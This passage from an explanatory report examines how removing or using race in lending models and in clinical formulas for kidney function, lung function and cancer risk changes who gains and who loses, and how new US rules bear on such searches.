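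Even when a search finds a model with a smaller gap between groups, the business side decides whether to use it. Some lenders accept no loss of performance. One vendor complained that modellers treat a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy as meaningful. Another asked why lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but will not accept a similar loss to reduce a gap. Evidence that alternatives lose little performance is therefore of limited use unless lenders are under pressure to adopt them. In the interviews, that pressure came mainly from federal examiners, who inspect lenders routinely, and much less from lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

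### The search under the 2026 credit rule

The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test. Whether a search breaks the new rule's ban on proxies meant to advantage a group probably depends on how the lender conducts it.

A training penalty is the hardest method to defend. If it makes the model score applicants higher for a feature because that feature is more common among women, the feature is a proxy for sex. The lender could answer that it never chose the feature, but it added the penalty to get this result.

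Random retraining is legally safer than a penalty because no feature gains weight for its connection with a group, and the lender picks from models it would have been willing to use anyway. A challenger would have to argue that the whole model is a proxy. Removing a feature to narrow a gap is also easier to defend than a penalty because it adds no proxy, although the lender still acts with the racial result in mind.

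That motive is risky because the CFPB, in explaining the rule, argued that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to decide by group, and cited lenders changing "unintended disparate outcomes" as part of that argument. A lender that picks one of several equally accurate models can answer that it applies the same model to everyone. The wording could be read to allow such a search but doesn't clearly protect it. Public bodies face similar uncertainty about motive until the Supreme Court decides the Montgomery County case.

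Some lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants and checking how their policies affect each group. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other disparate-impact laws. The rule does not prohibit this monitoring, and Regulation B still encourages lenders to test themselves for violations and correct any they find.

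One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. That is plausible for mortgages and in states with strong laws of their own. The interviews suggest that lenders elsewhere will search less often. According to Black and colleagues, the CFPB had essentially stopped reviewing lenders for disparate impact even before it changed the rule, so a lender that searched mainly to satisfy its examiners has lost its main reason to continue.

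## Evidence from medicine on who gains and who loses

Lenders and employers have mostly had to leave race out of their models, so researchers can rarely compare their decisions with and without it. Medicine allows that comparison. For decades doctors openly used race in formulas that estimate how well a patient's kidneys work or how likely a heart patient is to die. Since 2020 they have removed it from several of these formulas, and researchers can calculate each patient's result under both versions.

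Much of the pressure to remove race from medical formulas came from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 article by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones. They catalogued race-adjusted formulas in fields from cardiology to obstetrics and argued that many of them direct care away from Black patients. One American risk score for people in hospital with heart failure added three points for anyone who was not Black, so a Black patient with the same test results looked less likely to die and might get less attention from doctors. Vyas and colleagues wanted developers to ask whether the evidence for an adjustment is strong, whether a plausible mechanism explains it, and whether using it would reduce health inequalities or increase them. They did not propose removing race from every formula.

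### Kidney function

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood plasma they filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The standard equation of 2009, which its developers fitted to 8,254 people according to *Kidney function estimation equations*, also used age, sex and race. For a man with a creatinine level *c* above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

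GFR = 141 × (*c*/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black.

The race term raised a Black patient's estimate by about 16%. The usual explanation was that Black Americans have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine, which *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls a conjecture. The equation of 2021 leaves race out, and its developers refitted the other numbers:

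GFR = 142 × (*c*/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age.

In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20. The table shows the results of both equations for three men aged 55.

| Patient | Creatinine | 2009 estimate | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 3.60 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| White man | 3.60 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| White man | 3.35 | 19.6 | 20.8 |

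The new equation lets the Black man join the transplant waiting list, which the 2009 equation did not. If his GFR is falling by two units a year, his waiting time starts about ten months earlier. The white man with the same creatinine qualifies under both equations. The third man, who qualified under the old equation, now has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

The new equation is not clearly more accurate. In 2021, Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared both versions with directly measured GFR. The 2009 equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units for Black patients and 0.5 for everyone else. The 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 for everyone else. The typical error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for other patients grew. Deleting the race term from the old equation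 produced a larger error for Black patients, with estimates 7.1 units too low. With all three versions, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.

After ten months of work, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory adopt the 2021 equation immediately. It relied mainly on Inker's study but also considered the consequences for patients' care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. However, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Hsu and colleagues found larger errors when they removed race from equations based on creatinine. Inker's and Hsu's teams both got better results from cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle. Knowing a patient's race did not improve the estimate in equations that used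 cystatin C. An equation that combines it with creatinine comes closer to the measured GFR than one that uses creatinine alone, and has a smaller gap in errors between races.

In June 2022 the national transplant network required hospitals to use race-neutral estimates of kidney function for everyone who joined the waiting list. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not help Black patients already on the list, who might have joined earlier under the new equation. The network then told hospitals to credit those patients with the waiting time they had lost. By March 2024, hospitals had credited more than 14,000 people with an average of about two years each, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which manages the list.

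Some eligible patients got no waiting time back. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre in April 2024. The centre had changed the waiting time of 109, who gained 2.7 years on average, although half gained 1.7 years or less and one gained 21. Another 104 got nothing because the centre lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove when their GFR had reached 20. Nine had died. Waiting time helps decide who gets the next kidney, so each year returned to one patient moves others back. Whether that is fair depends on whether the old rule had wrongly kept Black patients waiting. Inker's figures suggest that on average it had, by overestimating their kidney function.

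### Lung function

Removing race from lung tests has had less predictable effects, because a low result helps patients in some settings and hurts them in others. A patient blows into a machine that measures how much air comes out in the first second. Software divides the result by the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 equations also used race, and set a lower expected amount for Black people than for white people. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* gives one reason for the change, which is that weak lungs carry a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race.

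Suppose a Black man exhales 2.25 litres. If the old equation predicts 3.0 litres for him, he scores 75%, and if the new one predicts 3.3 litres, he scores 68%. A common standard for firefighters excludes people below 70%, so the new score would disqualify him. But if he is a veteran with lung disease caused by his service, the same drop raises his disability rating from 10% to 30% and increases his pension. For a white man the changes tend to go the other way, because the old equation predicts a higher volume for him than the new one does.

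Researchers estimated the national effects by running both sets of equations on health surveys and transplant records covering 369,077 people. The new equations would more than double the number of Black Americans classified as having signs of lung impairment other than blocked airways, and cut the number of white Americans classified this way by 69%. About 754,000 Black adults might no longer qualify to be firefighters, and 1.27 million white adults might newly qualify, though most of these people will never apply. Disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

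The two sets of equations ranked people by their risk of breathing problems, hospital admission and death almost equally well, with the share of pairs ranked correctly differing by about one percentage point at most. As in the lending audit, this measure leaves out most of what matters, because the decisions depend on fixed cutoffs. At the usual cutoff for impairment, the race-neutral equations identified more of the Black patients who were ill, but also wrongly flagged more of those who were not.

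Comparing accuracy cannot easily settle whether the old or the race-neutral equations are right, because the dispute is partly about what counts as healthy. The old equations treated the lower average lung function among apparently healthy Black people as normal. If polluted air or poor housing had already damaged some of those people's lungs, the equations counted that damage as normal too. The additional false alarms from race-neutral equations can also do harm. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient, which could spare a frail patient a dangerous operation or deny a stronger one a cure.

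Hospitals are switching to race-neutral equations for assessing lung function. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that the health system and the University of California, San Francisco, have switched. It also reports that Khazanchi and colleagues called in 2025 for compensation for workers whose impairment the old equations had understated.

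### When the prediction only guides the patient's own care

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish polar from non-polar predictions. A prediction is polar when people gain if it errs in their favour, as when a formula helps decide who gets a place on a transplant list or a disability pension. Much of medicine uses non-polar predictions, where the patient has no reason to want an error in either direction. For example, someone deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, wants an accurate estimate of her risk of a heart attack. Paulus and Kent argue that doctors' reluctance to use race comes largely from polar decisions outside medicine, such as bail and lending, where the objections are stronger.

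In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (2023), Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani make the strongest case for using race in non-polar decisions. They show that patients of every race do better on average if doctors use race along with everything else that predicts illness. The mathematics is the same as in the general argument for accuracy, but the conclusion is more attractive because a doctor is supposed to choose what is best for the patient, whereas a court that detains a man on an accurate estimate serves the public at his expense. The result assumes that the doctor knows the true risks and that treating one patient takes nothing from another. It also leaves out any harm to patients from knowing that their doctor's formula uses their race.

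In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. Within three years, the cancer came back in 9.5% of white patients and between 12.5% and 13.8% of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. They built one model that used race and one that didn't, and assumed that doctors would closely monitor anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

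| Share of recurrences missed | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black patients | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| All patients | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out could lead to worse care for minority patients, and the table supports this for missed recurrences. But including race hardly changed the total number missed. The percentages imply that the model with race missed about ten fewer recurrences among minority patients and about ten more among white patients. It also flagged many more minority patients for tests when their cancer did not return. Among Asian patients in this group, the share flagged rose from 64% to 82%.

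The researchers calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs missed recurrences against unnecessary monitoring. At a 5% cutoff, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 unnecessary rounds of monitoring. Adding race raised the net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients by one or two percentage points of the maximum possible and lowered it by about as much for white and Black patients. Hispanic patients would have done better still if doctors had ignored both models and monitored everyone. These differences are small, and the data include only 554 Black patients, so the study is better evidence that adding race to the model changes who benefits than that it improves care overall. Separate models for each race did no better, probably because the groups were too small.

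### Family histories that mean different things

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a different reason for using race: the same entry in a medical record can be less reliable for one group. They used data on 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop bowel cancer within ten years. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a relative with the disease, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed it slightly more often. White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of developing the cancer than those who didn't, while a reported history made no detectable difference among Black participants.

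A model without race as an input has to give family history the same weight for everyone. The table shows each model's predicted odds relative to those for an otherwise identical white person who reports no family history.

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

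The model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. Adding race raised the share of Black people in the riskier half of the sample from 66% to 74%, so more of them would be offered screening, the reverse of what Vyas and colleagues feared. Ranking improved only slightly, from 60.6% of pairs ranked correctly to 61.3%.

Zink and colleagues attribute much of the result to missing family histories, but missing records alone cannot explain it. Suppose 12% of Black participants had an affected relative and only half of them reported it. Only about 6% of the people recorded as having no family history would then be recorded wrongly, and a reported history would still raise the odds of cancer by about 66%. Something else must also weaken the link between reported history and cancer. For instance, some participants may have named the wrong cancer,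 or their relatives may have been misdiagnosed. The difference between the races remained when the researchers coded family history in other ways and accounted for income, education and health insurance. Their case for adjusting today's models for race is therefore stronger than their explanation, and hospitals cannot assume that more careful interviews would make the adjustment unnecessary.

### Patients near the cutoff

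Large errors in predicted risk do not always lead to many bad decisions. Coots, who led the lending audit, tested this with Saghafian, Kent and Goel for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (2025). They took recommended models that use race, averaged race out of them, and applied both versions to data from two large American health studies. The versions without race gave substantially wrong estimates for some groups. Yet for each disease, at least 95% of people would have received the same decision with either version.

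The remaining few lose little, because their risk is close to the cutoff, where treatment does about as much good as harm. Suppose doctors screen anyone with at least an 8% risk, because the burden of screening one person is 8% of the benefit of finding a case. If they screen 300 people whose average risk is 15%, the net benefit is 300 × (0.15 − 0.08), equal to the benefit of finding 21 cases. If adding race changes the decision for 40 more people, whose risks are on average one percentage point from the cutoff, the extra net benefit is 40 × 0.01, or 0.4 of a case, which is about 2% of the benefit of screening the original 300.

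This is consistent with Manski and colleagues, who show that the gain is never negative but not that it is large. It makes the choice easier for a hospital that worries about losing patients' trust, because leaving race out of many screening decisions would do little harm to their health. The gain was much larger in the example of the 200 defendants because half of them were on the wrong side of the cutoff by five percentage points. Coots and colleagues add that using race may help more when care is scarce. A hospital with too few places has to turn away people who would clearly benefit, so misjudging who has the greatest need does more harm than misjudging someone at the point of indifference.

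### Finding something better than race

If race improves a prediction because it stands in for something else, a developer can try to measure that instead. Kidney formulas, for example, can use cystatin C in place of race. Khor and colleagues cite a formula for urinary infections in small children that once lowered the estimated risk for Black children. Researchers replaced race with the child's previous infections and how long the fever had lasted, without making the formula less accurate for any group. No comparable replacement was available for bowel cancer, where the effect of race probably reflects many differences in treatment and living conditions.

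The search for a better variable also fails when the outcome is unreliable. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* describes models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They are trained on doctors' decisions, which may differ from what patients needed. Adding race may cause these models to underestimate some groups' chances of admission, and the researchers suggest using race to check results instead. Bowel cancer recurrence is a safer outcome to predict because it does not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient, although doctors can still fail to record it.

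Changing an allocation rule sometimes helps more than changing a prediction. Black Americans often spent longer on dialysis than white Americans before joining the kidney transplant list. In 2014 the US transplant network began counting waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis session if that came before listing. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that the gap between Black and white listing rates then narrowed, although fewer people of every race joined the list. The rule is the same for all patients and doesn't require an estimate of how race affects the kidneys.

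### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Regulations of May 2024 apply it to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. The regulations, published in the eCFR, the government's online code, require hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. Both duties took effect in May 2025.

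A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In June, the health department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest remains in force, and the section on decision tools was still in the code in mid-July.

The regulation does not forbid race as an input or specify whether a hospital should remove it. Nearly every clinical formula uses age or sex, so the duty to look for risks also covers most race-blind tools. A hospital using a model like the race-blind one in Khor's study would therefore have a reason to check whether the model missed more cancers in some groups. That reason is weaker now that the department has dropped disparate impact from its Title VI rules, a change that KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)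 examines. Adding race to the model carries a separate legal risk under Title VI. To avoid both the missed cancers and a lawsuit, a hospital could lower the cutoff for everyone and pay for the extra tests.
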